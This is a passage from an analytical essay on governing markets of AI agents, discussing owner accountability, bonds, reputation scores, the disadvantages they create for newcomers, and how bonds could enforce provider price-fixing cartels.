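The central idea of *AgentCity* is that agents will behave well as a group if their owners are accountable and most of those owners are reasonable. The experiment tests whether agents cooperate under rules that hold owners accountable, but it cannot show whether a sanction would reach a real owner who lives abroad and refuses to pay. A reasonable majority may also not be enough, because a few reckless owners could cause most of the damage.

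ARIA plans a more realistic test, an arena in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy and sell real products and services. Entrants competing for prizes may find attacks that the designers did not anticipate, but entrants in a public contest are easier to hold accountable than anonymous strangers.

### An advantage for those who already have money

Even if bonds and scores deter fraud perfectly, they make it harder for newcomers to compete. In the database example, suppose the bond of 790 stays locked for a month. A provider that can raise money at 1% a month pays 7.90 to fund it and still makes about 16. A newcomer that has to pay 5% a month would spend 39.50 and lose about 15 on the same job, however good its work is.

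In Shavell's 2005 model, asset requirements keep out some people whose activities would do more good than harm, and the best requirement is always lower than the full harm a person could cause. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but would cost only about $100,000 on average. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude operators who were willing to pay the average cost and might have been reasonably careful.

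Agents with long records have a similar advantage, since newcomers are trusted less until they build records of their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* also notes preliminary evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. If agents negotiate constantly, many small gains could add up to a large difference in wealth.

Insurance could help a careful newcomer that can't post a bond of 10,000 but might still afford a premium of about 10. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction. Each user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent could spend on shared resources such as computing power. A market could also let newcomers post this starting grant as a bond. The bond would deter fraud only if a cheat could not collect another grant under a new name, so the market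 would need proof of personhood. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still make better use of an equal budget.

No reply can remove the whole advantage of a good record, because that advantage is what deters cheats from starting again under new names.

### Bonds that hold a cartel together

Providers can also use bonds to hold each other to promises that harm their clients. Suppose three providers divide 30 deals per period equally. Competition keeps the price at 70 per deal, so each makes a profit of 100 per period. If they agree to charge 140, each makes 800. But a provider that secretly charged 139 could win all 30 deals and make 2,370, a gain of 1,570.

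The threat of a price war might stop the three providers from undercutting one another, but a bond does so more directly. Each provider deposits 1,600 in a smart contract that slashes the deposit of any member whose advertised price falls below 140, so nobody gains by undercutting. At 1% per period, the deposit costs each member 16, compared with 700 in extra profit. The contract also needs no jury, because a program can read a public price far more easily than it can judge a market report. Bonds may therefore enforce price-fixing more reliably than they enforce good work.

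A reputation ledger can help the cartel too. Members could give bad ratings to any provider that undercuts them, and to anyone that subcontracts work to it. Clients that don't know the reason for the ratings might then avoid the cheapest honest provider.

The cartel's main weakness is that it can't slash an outsider. A permissionless market lets anyone enter, and a new provider that charges 100 could take much of the business. But clients may not trust a newcomer without a bond or a record, so the barriers that favour incumbents also protect the cartel.

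Members can also cheat on the cartel by offering private refunds or selling under another name. When new identities are easy to create, bonds therefore become weaker at enforcing collusion as well as honest dealing. Clients might also pay a member to leave. If all 30 clients paid 70 instead of 140, they would save 2,100 per period, enough over a few periods to cover the member's bond and lost profits. They would first have to find each other and agree to share the cost.

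A platform could ban such contracts and expel the members. Competition authorities could also prosecute, and a contract on a public blockchain would be unusually clear evidence of price-fixing. But if nobody knows who owns the agents, the authorities have no one to fine.
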